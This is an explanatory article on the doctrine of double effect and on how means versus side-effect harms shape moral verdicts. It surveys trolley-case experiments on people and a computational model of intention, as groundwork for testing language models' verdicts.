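# Intended means and foreseen side effects in the moral verdicts of language models

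## The doctrine of double effect and the question put to language models

The doctrine of double effect is a principle in moral philosophy that an act with both good and harmful effects can be permissible if the harm is neither the agent's end nor a means to that end, and if the good is great enough. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doctrine of Double Effect* traces the idea to Thomas Aquinas, who argued that a person may kill an attacker in self-defence if he does not intend the killing. Catholic moral theology adopted the principle, secular philosophers have debated it since the 1960s, and psychologists use it to describe how ordinary people judge harmful acts. Language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, now also give verdicts on such acts when asked, and researchers can test whether those verdicts fit the doctrine.

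Two stories about a runaway trolley isolate the distinction. In the switch case, the trolley is heading for five people who cannot get off the track. A bystander can throw a switch to send it onto a side track, where it will kill one person instead. In the loop case, the side track bends round and rejoins the main one, so the trolley would come back and kill the five from the other side if the one person on the loop were not heavy enough to stop it. Throwing the switch kills one person and saves five in both cases, but in the loop case the five live *because* the trolley hits the one.

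The philosopher Judith Jarvis Thomson gave both stories this form. *The Trolley Problem* (Thomson, 1985) also offers a simple way to tell a means from a side effect, which is to imagine that the one person vanishes just before the bystander acts and ask whether the bystander could still save the five. In the switch case he could, so the death is a side effect, an outcome that the agent foresees but the plan does not require. In the loop case he could not, because the trolley would run round the empty track into the five. Hitting the one is therefore a means, an outcome that the plan requires to reach the goal.

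People judge throwing the switch less permissible in the loop case than in the switch case, according to *Inference of Intention and Permissibility in Moral Decision Making*, by Kleiman-Weiner, Gerstenberg and colleagues. The paper, which calls the switch case the side track, draws on earlier work by the legal scholar John Mikhail. Thomson held that the bystander may turn the trolley in both cases. She granted that some people feel more uneasy about the loop, but she could not believe that a bit of extra track made a major moral difference. So the loop case has no agreed right answer, and a language model that gives the same verdict on both cases has not necessarily made a mistake. Its verdict may reflect a view like Thomson's, or the model may have missed the difference between the cases, and the verdict alone can't show which.

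In the footbridge case, which provokes a stronger reaction, a bystander can save the five only by pushing a heavy man off a bridge so that his body stops the trolley. Everybody Thomson asked said that the bystander may not do this. The collision is a means here too, but the bystander also shoves the man, and Thomson bases her explanation on the shove. She argues that toppling someone off a bridge infringes a right of his even if he comes to no harm, whereas turning a trolley onto a track does not in itself infringe anybody's rights. A difference between verdicts on the switch and footbridge cases therefore can't show by itself that the role of the death matters. The loop case is a better test because nobody in it touches anybody.

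### What the doctrine requires

Joseph Mangan's version of 1949, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reproduces, has four conditions, and an act must meet all of them:

1. The act itself is good or at least neutral.
2. The agent intends the good effect and not the bad one.
3. The bad effect is not the means by which the good one comes about.
4. The reason for allowing the bad effect is grave enough to be in proportion to it.

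In the switch case, the act meets all the doctrine's conditions. Turning a trolley is neither good nor bad in itself, the bystander is trying to save five people, the death of the one contributes nothing to the rescue, and most people would say that saving five lives is reason enough to accept one death. In the loop case, the act is still neutral and the numbers are the same, but the rescue now depends on the trolley hitting the man, so the act fails the condition that harm must not be the means to the good end. It is harder to say whether the bystander also intends something bad. Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues hold that he intends the trolley to hit the man but does not intend the man's death. Anyone who accepts that distinction has to explain why the doctrine should count against the act in the loop case at all, which philosophers call the closeness problem. The philosopher Frances Kamm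 went further and distinguished using a harm from intending it. As *On Automating the Doctrine of Double Effect* (Govindarajulu and Bringsjord, 2017) describes her doctrine of triple effect, an act can be permissible even when harm serves as a means, provided that the agent does not explicitly intend the harm.

The best-known example outside trolley problems is a pair of bomber pilots. Information Philosopher's *Double Effect* quotes the philosopher Michael Bratman's version from his book on intention. Both pilots want to weaken the enemy. Terror Bomber plans to terrorise the population by bombing a school and killing the children in it. Strategic Bomber plans to bomb a munitions plant. He knows that the children in a school next door will die, and after worrying about this a good deal, he has decided that destroying the plant outweighs their deaths.

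Suppose that the two raids kill the same number of children and help the war effort equally. The harm is then in the same proportion to the benefit, and both raids involve dropping bombs in a war, but they differ in whether the deaths are a means to the bomber's goal. Terror Bomber needs the deaths to cause terror and therefore intends them, while Strategic Bomber's plan would work just as well if the school were empty. Under the doctrine, the raid on the plant may be permissible, but the raid on the school is not.

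Under the doctrine of double effect, a harm that the agent foresees but does not intend still needs justification, though the doctrine is often misread as permitting any such harm. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a doctor who treats the pain of kidney stones with a lethal dose of morphine. The doctor may foresee the death without intending it, but that does not justify giving the dose. The good must be proportionate to the harm, and plausible versions of the doctrine also require the agent to look for a less harmful way to achieve it. A milder form sometimes permits harm as a means, but requires a stronger justification for it than for the same harm as a side effect. Anyone designing an experiment should keep this form in mind, because under it one would expect verdicts to shift with the role of the harm, but not always from yes to no.

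### Intending, wanting and expecting

The doctrine of double effect depends on what it means to intend something. Some philosophers have thought that an intention is just the right combination of desires and beliefs. *Two Faces of Intention* (Bratman, 1984) argues that it is a separate state, typically part of a plan to which the agent has committed himself. People decide in advance what they will do and then organise other things around that decision, which they don't do with ordinary desires. Someone who knows he cannot both play basketball and finish a paper today can rationally want to do both, but it would be irrational for him to *intend* both, because no plan that contains both can succeed. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intention* (2009) describes an intention as "not merely predominant desire".

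Expecting an outcome is different from intending it. Bratman imagines a runner who intends to run a marathon and knows that the race will wear down his sneakers. The runner also intends to get to the track by nine, as a means to running, so he works out how to get there. He does not work out how to wear down his sneakers, because he only expects that to happen.

Foot (1967), in *The Problem of Abortion and the Doctrine of the Double Effect*, drew the same contrast with deaths. Philippa Foot's runaway tram, the ancestor of the switch case, has a driver who steers away from five men towards one. If the one manages to cling to the side of the tunnel as the tram goes by, the driver does not jump down and finish him off with a crowbar. A judge who frames an innocent man to placate rioters, on the other hand, needs the man dead, and if the hanging fails he must arrange the death some other way.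 (Foot did not in the end accept the doctrine. She thought that the duty not to injure people is stricter than the duty to help them, and that this explains the two cases better: the driver must injure someone whatever he does, while the judge would be injuring one man in order to help others.)

An intention can cover things that the agent has not yet done. Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues describe a trolley heading towards one person on the main track. One switch would send it towards five people on a side track, and a second switch further along would send it onto an empty siding. Throwing the first switch looks dreadful until one learns that the agent also means to throw the second. They supposed that people who knew of this plan would call the first throw permissible, but left the experiment for later.

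The word "intentionally" can mislead in questions about intention. Bratman allows that the runner may wear down his sneakers *intentionally* without *intending* to, especially if they are a family heirloom and he notices the damage as he runs. In his view, people stretch the word to cover outcomes for which they hold the agent responsible. Psychological evidence supports this. Joshua Knobe found that people call a harmful side effect intentional more often than a helpful one, a pattern known as the side-effect effect. It is therefore safer to ask whether the bystander threw the switch *in order to* kill the man, as Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues did, than whether he killed the man intentionally.

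Knobe's finding also casts doubt on the doctrine as an explanation of people's moral verdicts. If disapproving of an act leads people to describe its harm as intended, then judgments of intention will correlate with condemnation even where they did not cause it.

### Permissible, blameworthy, required

A permissibility verdict is a judgment, given as yes or no or on a scale, of whether an act was morally allowed. Blame is a judgment of the agent. Foot separates the two with a case of merchants who sold cooking oil they knew was poisonous, and unemployed gravediggers who got hold of the same oil and passed it on to create orders for graves. Only the gravediggers needed the deaths, but both groups are murderers, and a defender of the doctrine need not think either less wicked. The defender claims only that the role of a harm in the agent's plan *sometimes* affects whether the act is permissible.

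A man turns a trolley away from two strangers and onto his own brother. Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues point out that an observer might think he values all lives equally, or might suspect that he wanted his brother dead. If he did want that, he is plainly to blame. Under the doctrine, the act itself was also forbidden, because he intended the death. Some critics reply that anyone at the switch may turn the trolley, whatever he hopes for, and that his motives affect only how we should judge him. Both sides can blame the man, so a test question about how bad he was won't distinguish their positions.

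Calling an act permissible is also a weaker claim than calling it required. Everyone Thomson asked about the driver's version said that the driver may turn the trolley, but only some said that he must. A person or a language model can consistently answer yes to "May he turn it?" and no to "Should he turn it?", so results from differently worded questions are not interchangeable.

### How a language model gives a verdict

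Govindarajulu and Bringsjord built the doctrine into software. They wrote its conditions as logical formulas, with a numerical value for each effect and a threshold that the net good must exceed. A theorem prover checks whether the conditions hold in a situation that someone has also described in formulas. A language model is usually tested without such formulas or a theorem prover. It receives a vignette, a short story in plain prose, and can distinguish a means from a side effect only from that prose. The tester prepares versions of the story that differ, ideally, only in the role of the harm, and asks the same question after each.

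Researchers can put questions from psychology experiments to language models with little change in wording. Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues had 100 people read trolley stories about a man named Hank and answer yes or no to two questions: whether it was morally permissible for him to throw the switch, and whether he threw it in order to kill those on the side track. Participants then used a slider to rate whether Hank more likely believed that all lives count equally or that only loved ones do. The share of participants who answer yes is a graded measure, whereas a model asked once gives only a yes or no.

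Testers can get around this in a few ways. They can ask for a rating, say from 1 to 7. They can also use the probabilities that a language model computes for every possible next token (a word or a piece of one) as it writes. If it gives "yes" 0.54 and "no" 0.36, with the remainder on other openings, then the probability of "yes" when only these two answers are considered is 0.54 / (0.54 + 0.36) = 0.6. Testers can't see these probabilities for some commercial models, so they ask the same question many times and count the answers.

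Whether a study finds an effect can depend on the measure it uses. Suppose a model's probability of answering "yes" is 0.95 in the switch case and 0.65 in the loop case. Its most likely word is "yes" both times, so a test that records only that word would miss the large effect of the role of the harm that the probabilities show. The 0.65 measures how likely one model is to produce a word after one particular text, not the share of people who said yes, and rewording the question can change it.

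A tester may also ask for reasons, and it matters whether they come before or after the verdict. A language model usually generates text from beginning to end, with each token conditional on those before it, so the reasons can influence the verdict only if they come first. Many current models write out some reasoning before they answer, whether or not the tester asks for it. Neither order guarantees that the stated reasons are the ones that led to the verdict. For example, a model could write that the bystander used the man as a means, yet give the same verdict on a version of the story in which the bystander did not.

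That leaves three questions, and a yes to one does not settle the next. First, does a model's permissibility verdict shift when the harm changes between a means and a side effect and the rest of the story stays the same? Second, if the verdict does shift, is the shift due to inferred intention, or would a surface feature such as a shove or a loop in the track produce the same shift? Inferred intention here means an estimate, based on what the agent did, of which outcomes he acted to bring about. Third, do the model's stated reasons agree with both the verdict and whatever produced it?

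## How strongly people distinguish harm as a means from harm as a side effect

How large a shift to look for in a language model depends on how much people's verdicts shift, which varies widely with the pair of stories. In *A Dissociation Between Moral Judgments and Justifications*, Hauser, Cushman and colleagues (2007) put trolley cases to about 5,000 volunteers on a Harvard website. They compared cases using only the first story each volunteer judged, so that earlier answers could not affect the result. In the switch case, 89% said that Denise, a passenger on the runaway train, may turn it onto the side track. In the footbridge case, 11% said that Frank may shove the heavy man.

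The shove could explain part of that 78-point gap. Hauser and colleagues point out that the gap could also arise partly because Frank creates a new threat whereas Denise redirects an existing one. They therefore also tested a much closer pair, the loop case and what is usually called the man-in-front case. In the man-in-front case, the track loops in the same way, but a heavy weight behind the man would stop the train without him, so his death is a side effect. In the loop case 56% permitted the act, compared with 72% in the man-in-front case, a gap of 16 points.

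The loop case is better compared with the man-in-front case than with the switch case, because the track has the same shape in the loop and man-in-front cases. Feltz and May (2017) report in *The Means/Side-Effect Distinction in Moral Cognition* that John Mikhail had used the same pair and found a similar gap, with 48% permitting the act in the loop case and 62% in the man-in-front case. They also list two failures to replicate the gap. Zimmerman (2013) found that 89% permitted the act in both cases, and May found 77% for both in an unpublished study.

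A far larger set of answers comes from the Moral Machine, a website about the ethics of self-driving cars that also offered the classic trolley cases. In *Universals and variations in moral decisions made in 42 countries*, Awad, Dsouza and colleagues (2020) analysed the choices of about 70,000 visitors, who each saw the switch, loop and footbridge cases in random order. Averaged over countries, 81% chose to sacrifice one person to save five in the switch case, 72% in the loop case and 51% in the footbridge case. The three cases ranked in the same order in every country.

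| Source of the figures | Switch | Man-in-front | Loop | Footbridge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hauser and colleagues | 89% | 72% | 56% | 11% |
| Mikhail, as reported by Feltz and May | – | 62% | 48% | – |
| Zimmerman, as reported by Feltz and May | – | 89% | 89% | – |
| May, as reported by Feltz and May | – | 77% | 77% | – |
| Awad and colleagues | 81% | – | 72% | 51% |

The question on the Moral Machine site was "What should the man in blue do?", so the figures don't quite measure whether people thought an action was permissible. Visitors also chose to take part, and of the roughly 20,000 who filled in a survey, three-quarters were men and three-quarters were under 32. The wording, the sample or the passage of time could each help explain why 51% accepted the push in the Moral Machine study and only 11% did in the Harvard study. Awad and colleagues cite evidence that younger generations accept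 such sacrifices more readily.

The nine-point gap between the switch and loop cases is small but fairly consistent. Awad and colleagues report a Cohen's *h* (a measure of the distance between two percentages) of about 0.10, but the standard formula gives about 0.21 for 81% and 72%, so the nine-point figure is safer to use. Awad and colleagues also summarise Many Labs 2, a replication project that put the cases to people in 19 countries. Participants significantly preferred acting in the switch case to acting in the loop case in 11 countries. The difference was in the same direction in six more, where the samples were smaller, and in the opposite direction in two, but it was not statistically significant in any of those eight.

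How often people distinguish the two cases also depends on whether they judge both in one session. Hauser and colleagues found that only 5.8% of people who judged the loop and man-in-front cases in a single session gave different verdicts, presumably because the texts are almost identical. The researchers then wrote to people who had seen only one of the cases, on average 20 weeks later. Of the 207 who replied, 33% permitted the act in the man-in-front case but not in the loop case. That overstates the share in the general population, because the researchers wrote only to people whose first answer fitted this pattern. A language model that gives the same verdict on both cases in one conversation is responding as most people do when they judge both in one session.

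The gap between the loop and man-in-front cases appeared in every subgroup large enough to test. It was 25 points among people with some exposure to moral philosophy (53% against 78%) and 13 points among those with none (57% against 70%). Hauser and colleagues found no reliable difference in how often the two groups gave the two cases different verdicts, but they tested this on people who had judged both cases in one session. So few of those people gave different verdicts that the test had little chance of detecting a difference between the groups. If the difference is real, the 25-point gap may be the fairer comparison for language models, since their training text includes plenty of philosophy.

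### Matched pairs, and the reasons people gave

Trolley cases are a narrow basis for a general claim. *The Role of Conscious Reasoning and Intuition in Moral Judgment* (Cushman, Young and Hauser, 2006) used 18 pairs of stories about boats, fires, sharks and chemicals as well as trains. Each pair was designed to differ in just one factor. Six pairs tested the action principle, that harm by acting is worse than harm by failing to act. Six tested the intention principle, that harm as a means is worse than harm as a side effect. The other six tested the contact principle, that harm is worse when the agent touches the victim. The 332 participants rated each act from 1 (forbidden) through 4 (permissible) to 7 (obligatory).

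In one of the closely matched intention pairs, Evan pulls a lever that drops a man off a footbridge into the path of a boxcar, so that the man's body will slow it and save five people. Dennis pulls a lever that diverts the boxcar away from five people onto a side track, and as a side effect the lever also drops a man off a footbridge in front of it. Neither Evan nor Dennis touches anyone. Participants rated Evan's act half a point lower than Dennis's.

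| Principle | Difference in mean rating for each pair, in points | Cohen's *d* | Sufficient justifications |
|---|---|---|---|
| Action | Pond 1.69, boat 0.98, car 0.90, ship 0.83, boxcar 0.70, switch 0.26 | 0.13 to 0.84 | 81% |
| Intention | Burning 1.12, boxcar 0.50, shark 0.30, speedboat 0.29, switch 0.28, chemical 0.24 | 0.15 to 0.70 | 32% |
| Contact | Boxcar 1.07, speedboat 0.89, foreseen burning 0.37, intended burning 0.24, aquarium 0.17, rubble 0.10 | 0.07 to 0.62 | 60% |

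Cohen's *d* is the difference divided by the standard deviation, which measures how widely the answers spread. All the differences were statistically significant except the one for rubble. But so many people rated both stories in each pair that even a difference of a quarter of a point is significant, and four of the six intention pairs differ by 0.3 points or less. The burning pair is the outlier, with a difference so large that generalising from it alone would greatly overestimate the typical effect.

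After the ratings, participants saw some of their pairs again, side by side, and had to explain why they had rated one act as more permissible. The researchers asked only about pairs where the ratings fitted the principle, and they counted an answer as sufficient if it named any factual difference between the stories that could account for the ratings. Participants usually gave a sufficient answer for the action principle, but they did so in fewer than a third of cases for the intention principle. In 22% of the intention cases they said they did not know how to justify their ratings, in 17% they denied any moral difference, and in 16% they offered a principle that did not fit their own answers. Others said they must have clicked the wrong button, or relied on facts that were not in the story.

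People could usually name the contact principle, but many then rejected it. One participant told Cushman and colleagues that pulling a line had seemed less active than pushing a man, but that this was now hard to defend.

Hauser and colleagues found that people were even worse at explaining why they judged the loop and man-in-front cases differently. Of the 68 people who did so, 45 left the explanation blank or assumed something not in the stories, and only three of the other 23 gave a sufficient reason. For the switch and footbridge cases, which differ in more ways that people can point to, 30% of usable explanations were sufficient.

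Both teams concluded that people can apply the distinction between means and side effects without being able to state it. On this evidence, if a language model judges harm as a means differently from harm as a side effect and then cites the doctrine of double effect to explain why, its verdicts match people's but its explanation does not.

### Personal force and the target of the intervention

In *Pushing Moral Buttons*, Greene, Cushman and colleagues (2009) tried to identify which feature of the footbridge case people object to. Their candidate was personal force, meaning that the force that hits the victim comes directly from the agent's muscles. Pushing someone with a pole involves personal force without touch, while using a switch to drop someone through a trapdoor involves neither.

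Each participant read one of four versions of the footbridge case. Participants rated pushing the man by hand about the same as pushing him with a pole, and working the trapdoor from beside him about the same as working it from a distance. But they rated pushing him with the pole clearly lower than working the trapdoor from beside him (*d* = 0.40). A second experiment, about an overloaded speedboat, gave the same pattern. On the seven-point scale, people rated pushing a passenger overboard by hand at 2.28 and pushing him with an oar at 2.33, but accelerating so that he tumbled off the back at 3.3. The contact effect reported in 2006 therefore seems to be due to force rather than touch.

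The harm was a means in every one of those footbridge stories. To see whether the two factors depend on each other, Greene and colleagues crossed them, with 366 people each judging one story about a man named Joe:

- In the loop case, the harm is a means and Joe uses no personal force.
- In the man-in-front case, the harm is a side effect and Joe uses no personal force.
- In "obstacle collide", Joe runs across a narrow footbridge to reach the switch and knocks a man off on the way. The harm is a side effect, with personal force.
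- In "obstacle push", Joe has to push the man out of the way to reach the switch. Greene and colleagues class this harm as a means, with personal force.

People rated obstacle push lower than each of the other three stories, which did not differ reliably from one another. Greene and colleagues concluded that personal force affects verdicts only when the harm is intended, and that intention may matter only when combined with something like personal force.

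Greene and colleagues class the harm in obstacle push as a means, but this is doubtful. Joe needs the man out of his way but doesn't need him to fall. If the man vanished, Joe could reach the switch more easily, so by Thomson's test the harm is a side effect. Greene and colleagues chose the story because the push is a separate movement that is both harmful and necessary, but they concede that the resulting harm is, strictly speaking, not necessary. The closeness problem therefore arises again in an experiment meant to measure the effect of intention.

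Their re-analysis of the 2006 data does not rely on that one story. They sorted the 19 stories in which the agent acts by whether the harm was a means or a side effect and whether the agent used personal force. Without force, the average rating was 4.25 for side effects and 3.58 for means, a drop of 0.67 points. With force, it was 4.53 and 2.92, a drop of 1.61. Both drops were significant, which contradicts the idea that the distinction between means and side effects has no effect without personal force. The averages are rough, though, because only three stories combined harm as a means with personal force, and stories in different groups also differed in plot.

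The conflict over the loop case remains. Greene and colleagues found no gap between it and the man-in-front case, and they attribute the earlier gap to wording. The older text of the loop case calls the victim an object ("The heavy object is 1 man"), whereas the man-in-front text has a man standing in front of the object. People may dislike seeing a man described as a heavy object. If so, some of those who could not explain their verdicts did not mention whether the harm was a means or a side effect because that had not influenced them.

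But the new experiment was too small to settle the question. With 152 people judging the loop case and 74 the man-in-front case, a conventional test would detect a true difference of 0.2 standard deviations only about three times in ten. Feltz and May calculate the difference at −0.02, with a 95% interval from −0.30 to 0.26. This interval fits poorly with a large effect but is consistent with most of the small effects found in 2006.

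*Throwing a Bomb on a Person Versus Throwing a Person on a Bomb* (Waldmann and Dieterich, 2007) proposes another explanation for the footbridge case. As Greene and colleagues describe it, people care whether the agent acts on the threat or on the victim. Turning a trolley acts on the threat in both the switch and loop cases, while pushing a man off a bridge acts on the victim. This explanation predicts little or no difference between the loop and man-in-front cases, and Waldmann and Dieterich found no difference.

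The obstacle collide case is hard to reconcile with this account, because people judged knocking the victim off the bridge no more harshly than turning the trolley. Greene and colleagues note that the account still holds if it covers only deliberate interventions on the victim, since Joe does not set out to knock the man down. Restricting the account this way makes intention part of the explanation.

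Finally, people may doubt that the footbridge plan would work, since a human body is unlikely to stop a trolley. Greene and colleagues asked participants what they thought would happen, and those who expected a worse outcome than the one described gave lower ratings. These expectations could have caused the lower ratings or been a rationalisation after the fact. The force effect remained after the researchers adjusted for them.

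### The pooled estimates

Feltz and May combined 101 published and unpublished studies, with 24,058 participants in total. They separately analyzed ratings from people who judged both means and side-effect cases, ratings from people who judged only one kind, and yes-or-no answers. In all three analyses, people judged the two kinds of case differently. In some studies, the agent touches the victim only in the means case, so Feltz and May also compared these with studies that lack this confound.

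| Measure | All studies | With personal contact | Without personal contact |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ratings, same people judge both cases (standard deviations) | 0.57 | 0.71 | 0.24 (0.05 to 0.42) |
| Ratings, different people judge each case (standard deviations) | 0.87 | 0.99 | 0.41 (0.02 to 0.80) |
| Yes-or-no answers (odds ratio) | 4.9 | about 7 | 2.18 (1.1 to 4.2) |

Brackets show 95% intervals. An odds ratio of 2.18 means the odds of a "yes" are 2.18 times as high for a side effect as for a means. The odds ratio of about 7 corrects a probable misprint in the paper, which gives the ratio's logarithm as 2.97. That value lies outside the paper's own interval of 1.50 to 2.45, and the reported test statistic fits 1.97.

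Removing contact cuts the effect by more than half on both rating measures but does not eliminate it. The remaining effect is uncertain, because its confidence intervals almost reach zero and results varied widely between studies. Feltz and May think the studies that found no effect were probably too small. They also consider whether the side-effect effect could hide the distinction by making bad side effects seem intended. If it did, people should condemn both acts, but in the failed replications they approved of both.

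Feltz and May leave open why contact makes so much difference. It might make people notice that the agent is using the victim. Or people might react to violence as a whole, of which harm as a means is only one part. A third possibility is that people differ. If half of them drew the distinction strongly and half ignored it, the average would be a moderate 0.5 standard deviations. A language model that showed no shift, or a shift twice the average, could then still resemble many individual people.

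### The shift to expect

A system that judges as people do should permit the act somewhat less often in the loop case than in the man-in-front case, by between zero and about 16 percentage points. The pooled odds ratio for cases without contact suggests a difference near the upper end of that range. If 72% permit the harm as a side effect, it implies that 54% permit it as a means, though its interval runs from 38% to 69%. The failed replications and the "heavy object" wording are reasons to expect a smaller difference. On a seven-point scale, a drop of a quarter to half a point would be typical of the 2006 pairs. If the tester compares the loop case with the switch case instead, the best guide is the gap of nine percentage points from the Moral Machine.

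Approval should drop by at least 30 percentage points from the switch case to the footbridge case, as in the Moral Machine data, and the drop could approach the 78 points found in the Harvard study. On rating scales, the pooled studies involving physical contact suggest a drop of 0.7 to 1 standard deviation.

The two contrasts also take very different amounts of data to detect. To have an 80% chance of detecting a drop from 72% to 56%, a tester needs about 140 independent answers to each version. For a drop from 89% to 11%, ten answers to each are usually enough.

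## Computing which outcomes of an act were intended

Thomson distinguishes a means from a side effect by imagining that the victim vanishes. This works well when there is one victim and one simple plan, but less well when the agent has several reasons for acting or the plan includes a later step. Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues proposed a calculation that also covers these cases. They draw the agent's decision as a graph, find the best choice, and check which outcomes that choice depends on.

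### A decision drawn as a graph

The graph is an influence diagram. Its decision nodes stand for the agent's choices, its state nodes for facts about the world, and its utility nodes for how much the agent gains or loses. Arrows run from causes to effects and never form a loop. In the diagram for the switch case, Hank's decision determines which track the trolley takes. The track determines whom it hits, the collision determines who dies, and the deaths determine Hank's utility.

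Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues assign 5 to the survival of the five and −1 to the death of the one. The other two outcomes, the five dying and the one surviving, can count as 0. Any action also carries a small penalty, set at 0.05 in Kleiman-Weiner's doctoral thesis extending the model, *Computational Foundations of Human Social Intelligence* (2018). Throwing the switch is then worth 5 − 1 − 0.05 = 3.95 to Hank, and doing nothing is worth 0.

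A policy, written σ, assigns a choice to every decision node. If chance plays a part, one policy can lead to several outcomes, and its expected utility is the average of their utilities, weighted by probability:

EU(σ) = Σ P(outcome | σ) × U(outcome)

Here U is the sum of the utility nodes, and P is the product of each state node's probability given the nodes that point to it. The best policy, σ*, has the highest expected utility. For Hank, that policy is to throw the switch.

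The next step is to find the best foreseen outcome, which Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues define as the outcome with the largest product of utility and probability under σ*. They keep only one outcome because efficient planning programs also plan for a likely course of events and replan if something goes wrong. The switch case has only one outcome to consider, in which the five live and the one dies.

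The definition is less reliable when outcomes are uncertain. Suppose that throwing the switch has a 95% chance of killing one person and a 5% chance of derailing the trolley and killing ten. If each death has a utility of −1 and the effort of throwing the switch is ignored, Hank should still throw it, because he can expect 1.45 deaths instead of five. But multiplying each outcome's probability by its utility gives −0.95 for the single death and −0.5 for the derailment, so the derailment is the "best foreseen outcome". Adding 10 to every utility would not change Hank's decision, but it would make the single death the best foreseen outcome, by 8.55 to 0. The standard trolley cases don't have this problem because their outcomes are certain.

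### Which outcomes the choice depends on

An intention, in the definition that Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues give, is a set of nodes and their values that meets three conditions:

1. The nodes have the values that the agent foresees under the best policy.
2. Removing the nodes from the diagram would change the best policy.
3. No smaller set of these nodes would change it.

In the switch case, removing the nodes for the five people leaves Hank with a loss of 1.05 if he throws the switch, so he would not throw it. He therefore intends to save the five. Removing the nodes for the one person raises the value of throwing the switch to 4.95, and Hank would still throw it, so the death is a side effect.

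It is less clear what removing a node means when other nodes depend on it. In the loop case, whether the trolley hits the five depends on whether it hits the man, so a diagram without that node leaves the fate of the five undefined. Kleiman-Weiner's thesis offers a clearer version, which is to fix the nodes at their foreseen values. In plain terms, one asks whether Hank would still throw the switch if the outcome were going to happen anyway. With the utilities above, the answers are:

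| Case | Outcome that happens anyway | Value of throwing | Value of not throwing | Hank's best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Switch | None | 3.95 | 0 | Throw |
| Switch | The five survive | 3.95 | 5 | Don't throw |
| Switch | The one dies | 3.95 | −1 | Throw |
| Loop | None | 3.95 | 0 | Throw |
| Loop | The trolley hits the man | 3.95 | 4 | Don't throw |
| Loop | The man dies | 3.95 | −1 | Throw |

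If the trolley were going to hit the man on the loop anyway, the five would be safe and Hank would not need to act, so he intends the trolley to hit the man. If the man were going to die anyway, say of a heart attack, Hank would still need his body to stop the trolley, so he does not intend the death. Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues reach the same two results.

The result for the collision depends on a margin of 0.05, the penalty for throwing the switch. Without that penalty, the two choices would tie at 4, and it would be unclear whether the best policy had changed.

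The third condition also needs a generous reading. Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues treat all the nodes about the five as part of one intention. But fixing any one of them (the trolley misses the five, say, or the five survive) is enough to change Hank's choice, so strictly each node is a minimal set by itself. Recovering the whole plan requires collecting the nodes from all the minimal sets.

The story with two switches, which Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues call the side-side track, shows why the calculation uses a policy rather than a single act. The first switch diverts the trolley from one person towards five, and the second sends it onto an empty siding. If each death counts as −1 and each throw of a switch as −0.05, doing nothing is worth −1, throwing only the first switch −5.05, and throwing both −0.10. The best policy is to throw both switches, and no deaths are foreseen under it.

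If the person were not on the main track, Hank would throw neither switch. If the five were not on the side track, he would throw only the first, because throwing the second would be pointless. He therefore intends to save both the one and the five, and he has planned the second throw before he makes it.

If the second switch might fail, the plan remains Hank's best only while the chance of failure is below 18%. At 18%, the expected deaths (0.9) and the effort (0.1) are together as bad as the one death he is trying to prevent.

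### Five people and two motives

Treating the five people as a single block hides a difficulty. Suppose that each has a separate node worth 1. If one node is removed, throwing the switch is still worth 4 − 1 − 0.05 = 2.95, so Hank still throws it. The value falls to 1.95 with two nodes removed and to 0.95 with three. Hank leaves the switch alone only when four are removed and the value is −0.05.

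There are therefore five minimal sets of four people, each leaving out a different person. The 2015 definition does not settle which four Hank intends to save. If an outcome had to appear in every minimal set to count as intended, he would not intend to save anybody. Requiring it to appear in only one gives the plainly better answer that he intends to save each of the five. The death on the side track still does not count as intended, because removing it only makes throwing the switch more attractive.

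An agent can also have two motives, each enough on its own to make it act. Suppose Hank wants to save the five but also hates the man on the side track, so that the man's death is worth +1 to him. Throwing the switch is now worth 5.95. If the five were going to survive anyway, Hank would still throw it to kill the man, by 5.95 to 5. If the man were going to die anyway, Hank would still throw it to save the five, by 5.95 to 1. Checking one outcome at a time would suggest that he intends neither. But if both were going to happen anyway, not throwing the switch would be worth 6, so he would not throw it. The minimal set therefore contains both outcomes, and he intends both.

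This is why the definition refers to sets. Kleiman-Weiner's thesis takes the idea from theories of causation, where two causes can each be enough to produce an effect. The thesis notes that such cases are somewhat contrived in the study of causes but very common in the study of intention, because people usually have many reasons for what they do.

An outcome can please Hank without being intended. If the man's death were worth only 0.03 to him, he would not throw the switch for that alone, because the effort has a disutility of 0.05. Saving the five would then be a minimal set by itself, and the death would be a welcome side effect. This calculation requires knowing what Hank values, and a bystander watching him throw the switch usually does not know that.

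### The closeness problem

Many people would find it too convenient to say that Hank intends the trolley to hit the man but does not intend his death. Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues suggest that people object more to the loop case because it involves an intention to harm. This explanation requires counting the collision itself as a harm, which is reasonable, but being hit by a trolley is so bad largely because it kills.

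Foot raised the problem with a story about cave explorers, which *Quinn on Double Effect* (Fischer, Ravizza and Copp, 1993) quotes at length. A fat man gets stuck in the mouth of a cave, trapping the rest of the party behind him as flood water rises. They have a stick of dynamite. Suppose they argue that they don't intend his death and want "only to blow him into small pieces". Foot thought that defenders of the doctrine would rightly reject this excuse. But if defenders count anything very close to the agent's aim as part of it, they have to explain how close an outcome must be to count.

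The philosopher Jonathan Bennett raised the same problem for the Terror Bomber case. The bomber's plan requires only that the civilians seem dead until the war ends, so it would work just as well if they came back to life afterwards. Delaney, in *Two Cheers for "Closeness"*, describes the general worry that what looks like a single bad, intended effect may turn out to be two closely connected effects, a neutral one that the agent intends and a bad one that he only foresees.

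An influence diagram can distinguish Bennett's case from the loop case. Suppose the civilians look dead because they *are* dead, and their looking dead spreads the terror. The deaths then lie on the path from the bomb to the goal. If the civilians were going to die anyway, the terror would follow without a raid, so by the fixing test Terror Bomber intends the deaths. In the loop case, the death lies off the path because the collision stops the trolley whether or not the man survives.

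One can instead draw the bombing with one arrow from the blast to the deaths and another from the blast to the appearance of death. Under the test, the deaths are then no longer intended. *Byproducts, Side-Effects, and the Law of War* (2023) describes a "sophisticated" terror bomber of this kind, for whom the deaths would be side effects of making civilians appear dead. The test gives a definite answer for each diagram but can't determine which diagram is right.

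The philosopher Warren Quinn tried to avoid relying on closeness. As Fischer and colleagues explain, he distinguished direct from indirect harmful agency, regardless of whether the agent intends the harm itself. In direct agency, the agent deliberately involves the victims in something to further his purpose through their involvement, and they are harmed as a result. In indirect agency, he either intends no such involvement, or the involvement he intends does not contribute to the harm.

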